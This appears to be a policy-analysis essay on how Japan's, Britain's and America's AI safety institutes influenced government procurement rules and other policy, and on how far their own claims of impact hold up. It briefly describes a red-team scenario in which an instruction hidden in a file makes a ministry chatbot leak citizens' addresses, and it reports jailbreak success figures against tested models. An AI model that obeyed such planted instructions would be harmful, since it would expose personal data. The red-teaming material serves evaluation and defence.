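J-AISI published two guides in September 2024, seven months after it opened. The first, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, is now in its third edition (Japan AI Safety Institute, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, 2026). It is for managers at companies that develop or provide AI systems, mainly systems built on large language models. J-AISI sorts the checks into ten "perspectives", such as harmful output, privacy and robustness. For each one, it gives the result to aim for, some things that could go wrong, and sample questions for testers. The managers responsible for a system normally evaluate it themselves and repeat the evaluation over the system's life, though J-AISI also recommends using outside experts for a more independent view.

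The Japan AI Safety Institute added questions about images in March 2025. For the July 2026 edition, it collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents on AI agents, according to its summary. It then added an eleventh subject, "observation and control", which covers whether people can see what an agent is doing and stop or correct it.

The second guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), divides an exercise into three stages: planning and preparation, planning and carrying out attacks, and reporting with a plan for improvements. For the trial it added in March 2025, the institute attacked a system that looks up documents before answering, according to its page on the guide.

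Suppose a ministry has a chatbot that reads internal files to answer questions from the public. In the first stage, the ministry might choose a team and set up a copy of the chatbot for it to attack. In the second, the team writes a risk scenario, such as an outsider obtaining citizens' addresses. It then writes an attack scenario to cause this, perhaps by hiding an instruction in a file that the chatbot will read. The team carries out the attack and records the result. In the third stage, the team reports its findings and the ministry decides what to fix. The Japan AI Safety Institute supplies samples of the main documents: the two kinds of scenario with their results, a report on the exercise and a final report.

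Both guides are voluntary, and J-AISI warns that its list of perspectives isn't complete.

### From the guide to the purchasing checklist

The purchasing rules are in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI. The first edition dates from 27 May 2025. A council of senior officials approved the second on 12 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 September. The agency classes the guideline as "Normative", which means ministries have to follow it. It doesn't apply to systems that handle state secrets or other sensitive security information.

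Officials planning a purchase use a checklist of 33 requirements to write the specification that bidders must meet. In a footnote, the agency credits J-AISI's evaluation guide and the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries publish, among its sources for the checklist. The footnote might be new in 2026, but the agency's revision history mentions moving descriptions of the checklists from the main text into footnotes, so the credit may well have been in the 2025 edition too.

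The checklist bears out the footnote. Its last ten headings are J-AISI's ten perspectives in the same order, with two changes.

| J-AISI's perspective | Digital Agency's heading | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Same | 16 |
| False information and manipulation | Same | 17–19 |
| Fairness and inclusion | Same | 20–21 |
| High-risk and unintended use | Unintended use | 22 |
| Privacy | Personal information, privacy and intellectual property | 23–25 |
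| Security | Same | 26–28 |
| Explainability | Same | 29 |
| Robustness | Same | 30 |
| Data quality | Same | 31–32 |
| Verifiability | Same | 33 |

The agency must have taken its headings from J-AISI, because they don't match the most obvious common source, the AI Guidelines for Business. J-AISI based its guide partly on those guidelines, which also have ten principles, but their list is different, starting with human-centred AI and ending with innovation. The agency probably dropped "high-risk" from the fourth heading because it judges high-risk uses separately.

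The checklist also comes with a table of example measures and their sources. The agency credits J-AISI's evaluation guide for examples under 13 of the 33 requirements, and other J-AISI publications for examples under two more.

One of those two shows how a new institute publication was used in the rules. In January 2026, J-AISI released a book on responding to AI incidents. The book was on the agenda of the Advisory Board on the Utilization of Advanced AI on 10 March, according to *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向* (2026), a Digital Agency paper for the meeting. The revision history for June records an addition to the purchasing section about making systems easier to control. The measures listed for this in the table are switching at once to another model version, removing malicious training data, and keeping a separate control interface that still works when the system fails. The agency credits all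 three to J-AISI's book.

The route of influence is well documented, because the guideline gives J-AISI a place on the board and in its secretariat, and one of the board's jobs is to review the guideline. But according to J-AISI, the Digital Agency is one of the government bodies that discuss J-AISI's policies through a liaison conference. The agency's use of the guide is therefore better evidence of influence than an institute citing itself, but weaker than use by a foreign government would be.

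The red-teaming guide has had less visible influence. The agency mentions red teams as one possible way to test a system before release, but doesn't cite J-AISI's guide there. Red teaming is such a common idea that the mention doesn't show the guide influenced the agency.

### How much of it is mandatory

J-AISI's advice becomes less binding at each step from the guideline to the supplier. Ministries have to follow the guideline, but the checklist's "basic" requirements should only in principle go into every specification. Thirteen requirements include examples from the evaluation guide. Nine of these are basic for all purchases, and the other four are basic only in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system or it handles personal information.

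The example measures are optional. A bidder can propose a different way to meet a requirement, and the official judges whether it is good enough. Suppliers have no direct duty under the guideline, so a requirement binds them only if the official puts it in the specification or contract.

Officials can also leave out basic requirements that don't suit the purchase. The agency says, for example, that a system for searching large numbers of internal documents might not need the requirements on harmful output and false information. It also warns that applying the whole list to a small trial could be excessive. When a ministry uses an online service on the provider's standard terms, there may be no specification. The official then has to check whether those terms conflict with the checklist, and consider an individual contract if the ministry needs more protection.

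A second checklist covers contract terms, such as who owns the chatbot's output and what the supplier must do after an incident. In its footnote to this checklist, the agency credits the AI Guidelines for Business and two economy ministry guides, but doesn't name J-AISI. J-AISI therefore contributed mainly to the technical requirements.

Requirement 16, on harmful output, shows how the steps work together. If a ministry wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits, the official writing the specification requires the supplier to limit harmful output, "such as information about terrorism or crime and offensive language". J-AISI describes the result to aim for in almost the same words.

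To check this, J-AISI suggests entering prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and prompts that invite discriminatory language. The tester sees whether the system refuses or at least leaves out the harmful content. J-AISI asks whether the system can refuse. In the purchasing table, the agency turned this question into an example of what the supplier should provide, namely a mechanism that makes the system refuse.

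In an invented example, the supplier enters 200 such prompts and the chatbot handles 196 safely, a success rate of 98%. Neither J-AISI nor the agency sets a pass mark, so the official has to look at the four failures. Four mild insults might be acceptable after a small fix, but one usable set of instructions for an attack probably wouldn't be. The agency suggests asking for documents showing how the mechanism works and how the supplier measured harmfulness. If the ministry signs a contract that includes requirement 16, it can hold the supplier to wording that began as voluntary advice.

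### Does the checklist change any contract?

The requirements may still change little in practice. The companies behind the leading models already train them to refuse dangerous requests, so a supplier might meet requirement 16 without doing anything new. An official might also paste the whole checklist into a specification and accept a bidder's assurance that it meets every item.

The agency also cites its own guidebook on the risks of text-generating AI, a quality guideline from a public research body, and the communications ministry's security guideline. The papers for the March meeting included a comparison with other governments' purchasing rules. Without J-AISI, the checklist would almost certainly still have covered harmful output, privacy and security. J-AISI probably had more influence on how the agency organised the requirements and which tests it suggested.

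The best way to test the objection is to search ministries' published tender specifications for distinctive phrases from the checklist, and compare specifications from before and after May 2025. One such phrase is in requirement 29, under which people should be able to check the basis for an output "within a technically reasonable range". J-AISI also uses this phrase. If 2 of 20 earlier specifications and 15 of 20 later ones included a similar requirement (invented figures), the guideline would probably have changed what ministries ask for.

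An investigator would need the winning bids to find out whether the checklist changed what ministries bought. The strongest evidence would be a ministry rejecting a bid, or a supplier changing its product, because of one of the checklist's requirements. Even if the supplier had changed nothing to win the contract, a specification copied from the checklist would still be useful to the ministry if something went wrong later.

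Two sets of government reports could also show which requirements officials kept and which they dropped, though they don't have to mention J-AISI. Each ministry's chief AI officer reports to the advisory board about once a quarter on the generative AI systems the ministry runs. The Digital Agency separately checks ministries' plans and how they are dealing with risks.

J-AISI can also affect individual purchases through the board. Ministries have to report projects that may be high-risk, and the board advises them on how to reduce the risk. One of the agency's examples of such a project is a system that writes and sends email replies without an official checking them. If J-AISI's representative persuaded a ministry to keep a person in charge of sending, the institute would have changed the system without changing the guideline.

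The next edition of the guideline will be a better test of J-AISI's influence. J-AISI published its questions about AI agents on 7 July 2026, less than four weeks after officials approved the current guideline, which leaves the detailed rules for agents until later. If the next checklist adds a heading on "observation and control", with questions in J-AISI's order, it will be fairly clear that they came from J-AISI.

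### Other Japanese documents

The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary advice for companies that develop, provide or use AI. J-AISI and the economy ministry jointly run the secretariat of the study group that updates the guidelines, which gives the institute a good opportunity to influence the text. The ministries published version 1.2 in March 2026.

The guidelines and J-AISI's guide share a definition of AI safety, but it is hard to tell which had it first. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) credited the definition to its own guide in an April 2026 report on its testing software, but the guide's July edition credits it to version 1.2 of the guidelines. The ministries may have taken the definition from J-AISI, which then cited the guidelines as the higher authority. Comparing the 2024 edition of the guide with the versions of the guidelines published before and after it would show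 where the definition first appeared.

The national AI basic plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025 under the AI Promotion Act, assigns J-AISI more work. According to J-AISI, the plan calls for roughly doubling its staff right away, carrying out technical evaluations of AI models and understanding the risks better. J-AISI had about 30 people in March 2026, so doubling would still leave it much smaller than UK AISI.

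In July 2026 the cabinet revised what appears to be the same plan. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the revision to rapid innovation, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If the revised plan resembles J-AISI's advice on cyberattacks, that may be because both were responses to Claude Mythos.

J-AISI's evaluation guide has led to guidance for particular industries. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイドの公開* announces a version for health care, which divides the checks among five phases of a system's life so that companies with few specialists can use it. A guide for robots followed in July 2026 (Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026)). The health-care guide credits the original, but its authors belong to a working group that J-AISI set up. Adoption by a health regulator would be much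 stronger evidence of outside use.

Companies have also helped with J-AISI's free testing software, which puts the two guides into practice. About ten joined a task force in October 2025 to comment on it and suggest improvements. More than 30 organisations take part in the industry working group. A company's published test report that followed J-AISI's perspectives would be better evidence of use than these figures, especially if the company had changed something as a result.

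Japan also has a crosswalk with NIST that compares the AI Guidelines for Business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. J-AISI's summary of its evaluation guide has a simpler table showing which of the ten perspectives appear in each of five foreign documents, including NIST's framework and its supplement on generative AI. J-AISI consulted all five when it wrote the guide, so the overlap is evidence that NIST influenced J-AISI, not the reverse.

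### The same check in the United States and Britain

US federal agencies buy AI under memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The main ones from 2025 are M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. Both date from April, before the US institute was renamed as a centre, so a search for its work in them has to use the older name, US AISI. A reference to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would count as NIST's influence, because the framework predates the institute. An instruction for the centre to write guidelines or help agencies would count as an assigned role.

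The centre's agreement to support evaluations for the USAi purchasing platform is that kind of role. If the General Services Administration made one of the centre's tests a condition for suppliers, a tender document or contract would show the same move from advice to obligation as in Japan.

In Britain, the documents to check include the government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, and its guidance on buying AI. A passage would count as an attributed use if it told departments to ask suppliers for results from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and named the institute as the reason, but not if it only explained what the institute does. UK AISI's work on dangerous capabilities is less useful to a department buying an ordinary chatbot than J-AISI's guide would be.

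Some British work indirectly informed Japan's government purchasing rules. It was one of many sources, and nothing links it to a particular requirement. J-AISI lists Inspect and the interim International AI Safety Report among the tools and documents it consulted for its evaluation guide. It also credits the British institute's founding paper for a note that risks to society include physical, psychological and economic ones. The Digital Agency then used the guide for its checklist.

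| Rule or document | Institute work credited | Binding on whom | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Agency guideline: purchasing checklist | J-AISI's evaluation guide, incident book and manual for chief AI officers | Ministries; suppliers only through specifications and contracts | Attributed use |
| Digital Agency guideline: red teaming before release | None in that passage | Nobody; it is one suggested method | Resemblance |
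| AI Guidelines for Business | Shared definition of AI safety, origin unclear | Nobody; voluntary | Resemblance; J-AISI also has an assigned role |
| National AI basic plan | More staff and tasks for J-AISI | The government | Assigned role |
| Health-care evaluation guide | J-AISI's evaluation guide | Nobody; voluntary | Attributed use, by J-AISI's own working group |
| USAi agreement in the United States | CAISI's help with evaluations | The two agencies that signed it | Assigned role |

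## Checking the institutes' own claims of policy impact

The Digital Agency credited J-AISI in its footnotes, so a reader can confirm that link without relying on J-AISI's word. For UK AISI and the American centre, the claims of influence have often come from the institutes themselves, and ministers have repeated some of them. Some of these claims are accurate, but the people making them have budgets to defend, so each claim needs support from a document someone else wrote.

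### Ten claims and the rule for choosing them

UK AISI made many of its claims in three posts. Its chair wrote the *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024) for the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then director and chief technology officer, marked the institute's first anniversary that November. *Our 2025 year in review*, by a later director, Beaumont (2025), listed ten achievements.

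The government issued a factsheet explaining how it would use the institute's newly published *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of test results. The science department described the institute's year in its annual report (DSIT, 2026), published eight days before the government broke up the department. The main source for the American centre is NIST's list of the centre's work.

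The table includes only claims that meet three conditions. An institute, its parent department or a minister published the claim. The claim credits the institute with something outside the institute that had happened, or should have happened by December 2026. Some kind of document ought to contain a trace of it. Where several texts make the same claim, the table uses the most specific version.

This rule leaves out aims, such as the AI Security Institute's hope "to shape global policymaking" and the American centre's task, according to NIST, of helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". It also leaves out changes to companies' products, which need separate treatment because they are not changes to rules.

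| Claim | Who made it | Document that should bear it out | What the record shows | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "several joint testing exercises with the US government" | Ilott and Leung | American reports on the same tests | Two joint reports; a NIST draft cites one of them | Attributed use, in a footnote |
| "secured commitments from 16 AI companies" | Ilott and Leung | The Seoul commitments and papers on who drafted them | The commitments exist, but nothing shows the institute's share in them | Claim only |
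| "driving global AI safety standards" | Ilott and Leung | A draft or published standard | A 2025 ISO/IEC proposal names Inspect as a tool; no clause leads back to UK AISI | Claim only |
| Evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene" | Ilott and Leung | A government decision that cites the institute | Ministers cited its findings or advice in September and November 2026 | Attributed use, in statements but not in law |
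| "The international network we helped launch two years ago" | Beaumont | The network's founding documents | Britain took part from the start, in 2024 | Cooperation confirmed; no rule to grade |
| Exercises "ensure that the UK is not caught off guard" | Beaumont | Exercise reports or revised emergency plans | Nothing public | Claim only |
| The Trends Report "will be used to inform policy decisions" | Government factsheet | A policy text that cites the report | A minister's statement in September 2026 used a newer finding | Claim only |
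| Inspect is "an international reference point for AI evaluations" | DSIT | Foreign guidance that names Inspect | J-AISI's guide, a NIST draft and the ISO/IEC proposal name it | Attributed use, as a tool |
| The network's consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" | NIST | The network's text and earlier CAISI drafts | CAISI hosted the meeting, and its own draft was still open for comment | Resemblance |
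| An agreement "will support AI evaluation at the stage of federal procurement" | NIST | A tender or contract that requires a CAISI test | Two agencies signed the agreement; no such requirement is known | Assigned role |

The claim about Inspect holds up because other governments named it for their own reasons. Beaumont's claim about the network holds up mainly because of the word "helped". UK AISI's chair wrote in May 2024 that the institute wanted to build such a network, so it was well under two years old in December 2025. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) credits the United States with launching it at the Seoul summit. "Helped launch" is consistent with that account and with one in which Britain did most of the work.

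### Joint tests with the Americans

Ilott and Leung's claim about joint testing is easy to check. They named a partner (US AISI), an activity and a starting date (April 2024, when the British and US governments signed their agreement). US AISI would also have known if British officials had made up the tests.

The American record supports these claims. NIST lists joint tests that the two institutes ran on models before release. The published reports cover two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two is slightly fewer than "several", but the institutes may have run other tests without publishing them.

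The tests also had a small effect on a policy text, the footnote in US AISI's misuse guidance. The two institutes continued to cooperate after the US administration changed and both were renamed.

Ilott and Leung claimed only that the two institutes were "working together" to define best practices, and that claim holds. It would go too far to say that the institutes had agreed on a common testing standard, which is harder than running a test together. The international network has since published key practices for measuring AI alongside a list of open questions, according to NIST, so its members had evidently not settled everything.

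### Who secured the Seoul commitments?

In the same post, Ilott and Leung wrote that "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies" at the Seoul summit. If the institute deserved the credit, this might be its largest effect on any rule, because the EU code's drafters used the commitments as a source.

Sixteen companies did make the commitments, but it is unclear who "we" refers to. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit, and two officials in a British government institute could use "we" for either the institute or the government. A reader of an anniversary post about the institute's achievements will take it to mean the institute.

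The progress report is better evidence of what the institute did, because the institute's chair wrote it in the week of the summit. The chair listed the institute's announcements for the summit: its first published test results, the interim International AI Safety Report, Inspect, an office in San Francisco, a partnership with Canada, and new staff. The list does not include the companies' commitments, and the chair described the team as "attending" the summit. The omission is not conclusive, because governments often keep an agreement quiet until everyone has signed.

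The commitments also drew on safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023, so some of the companies were promising to do things they already did.

It would be more accurate to say that the British government co-hosted a summit at which 16 companies made commitments, and that institute staff attended. The staff may well have advised on the text, since the government had few other experts on the subject. A draft showing their edits would justify a higher grade for the claim.

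Ilott and Leung added that the institute was working with others to "flesh out specific thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the British framework still lacked definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and put this first on its list of gaps.

### Changes to companies' safeguards

The institutes have better evidence of their effect on companies than on policy. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that UK AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". The lawyer Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts in 2025 of working with UK AISI and CAISI on safeguards. UK AISI welcomed these accounts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.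 Companies like to appear cooperative, but they have less reason than the institute to publicise weaknesses in their own products.

Beaumont wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", and that an exercise with the security company Grey Swan had identified 62,000. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports what appear to be the same Grey Swan results in more detail, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models producing more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4%. The 62,000 figure probably counts successful attacks, thousands of which may have exploited the same weakness, so it can't be compared with the "dozens".

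"Lead to" also suggests that changes reliably follow. A peer said in June 2026 that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos although UK AISI had found ways round their safeguards. The company may have fixed some problems before launch, so both accounts can be true. Safeguards show some sign of general improvement. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that the institute's testers once found a general way round a model's safety rules in minutes, but needed several hours for a later generation. But companies were also improving safeguards for their own reasons.

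A company can reverse such a change in its next model, and its competitors don't have to copy it. Narayan's claim may even have made a new rule less likely, because he made it in reply to a question about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments.

### Wording that can't be wrong

The factsheet's claim that the Trends Report "will be used to inform policy decisions" is almost impossible to disprove. A report can "inform" an official who changes a decision because of it, reads it and decides the same thing as before, or only sees the summary in an email. The government named no decision, department or date. It would probably have published the same sentence whatever officials planned to do with the report, so the sentence is almost no evidence that the report influenced policy.

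The phrase "helped shape" doesn't show how much credit someone deserves. If fifty people comment on a code and the drafters change one word for each of them, all fifty helped shape it. In his October 2026 speech, Narayan promised that the institute would take "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards", but nobody will be able to establish whether it did. He also promised to publish an initial list of areas for progress that afternoon, which anyone could check. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* refers to raising "standards across the sector" without naming a standard.

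Any influence the Trends Report had on policy is especially hard to trace because, according to CIR Magazine, UK AISI did not intend the report to make recommendations. Recommendations are the easiest thing to compare with later rules, so without them an investigator has to work from findings, such as UK AISI's result that models started completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025.

Here is an invented version of the factsheet's sentence that could be tested:

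*By December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre will decide whether to change its Cyber Assessment Framework because models can now complete expert-level cyber tasks. It will publish its decision and its reasons.*

This version specifies a finding, a decision-maker, a document and a deadline. The centre doesn't promise that the framework will change, so it could consider the finding, reject it and still keep the promise. If the centre published nothing by the deadline, the claim would be false. A claim about a past change should also quote the text before and after it.

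DSIT's annual report did not measure the institute's influence, although the department's research budget for the four years to 2030 includes £240 million for the institute. The department described the publication of the Trends Report as a key achievement but did not say what anyone had done with it. The institute falls under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the share of adults who recently saw potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share fell from 68% to 66% in the year to mid-2025, but tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons are very unlikely to have caused the fall.

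### The case for secrecy

The institutes have good reasons for leaving some claims unsupported. Ilott and Leung explained that UK AISI can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted to make one. Companies also expect the institute to protect their commercial secrets, and it could lose access to their models if those secrets leaked.

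By convention, British civil servants also advise ministers in private so that they can be frank. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with companies. The Prime Minister's decision to publish the institute's letter in November 2026 was an exception.

This defence works well for Beaumont's claim about exercises and briefings, where a lack of public evidence means little. It is weak for claims about international standards, summits and foreign use of Inspect, because other people take part in those and much of the work is public.

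Secrecy is also easier to justify for the content of advice than for its existence. A year after each briefing, the institute could publish the date, the department and the subject, and say whether a decision followed, without revealing any test results. Someone with security clearance could check the rest. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already does this for the intelligence agencies. Its members are parliamentarians who see classified material and publish reports with the sensitive parts removed. A similar body could compare Beaumont's account of the exercises with what departments did afterwards.

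### What outsiders have concluded

Outside assessments of UK AISI are mostly favourable, but they tend to concern its expertise rather than whether its work has changed any rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, for example, called it "an internationally recognised centre of expertise" but criticised its dependence on voluntary cooperation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri called UK AISI "highly effective", but much of their evidence comes from the government, so they partly repeat the claims that need checking. They cite DSIT's annual report for the vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, the institute's own blog for the spread of its tools, and a government press release for the number of similar bodies abroad.

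They also suggest that ten other countries set up such bodies partly because they saw UK AISI's success. The dates make that doubtful. The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain, and Ilott and Leung already counted ten equivalents a year later, when UK AISI had published little. The other governments more likely copied the idea than responded to results.

Iyer, summarising a comparison of the institutes by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, is more cautious. The institutes have very little regulatory authority, and their need for good relations with companies raises fears of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. But Iyer also cites the effect of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework on Japanese guidelines as an example of the institutes' role in standards, although that framework is older than any of the institutes.

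Raconteur pointed out that UK AISI had published only two detailed evaluations, which leaves outsiders little to check. In *The UK's AI Security Institute* (PoliticsHome, 2026), Taylor asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew, and described it as treading "a delicate path". Chi Onwurah evidently did not think Narayan's assurance in April had settled the matter, since she asked in a House of Commons letter of September 2026 what confidence the government had in developers' own pre-release tests.

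Auditors have done little to check the institutes' claims. The National Audit Office checks the accounts of government departments to see whether they spent money properly, but it seems not to have published a study of the institute's influence.

These observers also disagree about what the institute should do next. The committee regards the institute's lack of a statutory power to access models as a critical gap. Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that access is fragile. They cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

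But Cavanaugh and Camilleri put more weight on work that doesn't depend on seeing models early. For example, they want the institute to help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body could then use those requirements to certify the firms. This would make the institute's influence much easier to trace, because the requirements would be written down and the accreditation body could name their source.

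Assessments of the American centre are bleaker, mainly because, as ABC News reported, it has stopped publishing its research. It still issues guidance, and NIST's list includes a new document on responding to incidents.

The centre's influence may soon be even harder to check. The three officials due to move to the White House are to report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who run the White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity, according to the account relayed by Reuters. If the centre then claimed that its findings had changed White House policy, the officials' own bosses would be the people best placed to confirm it.
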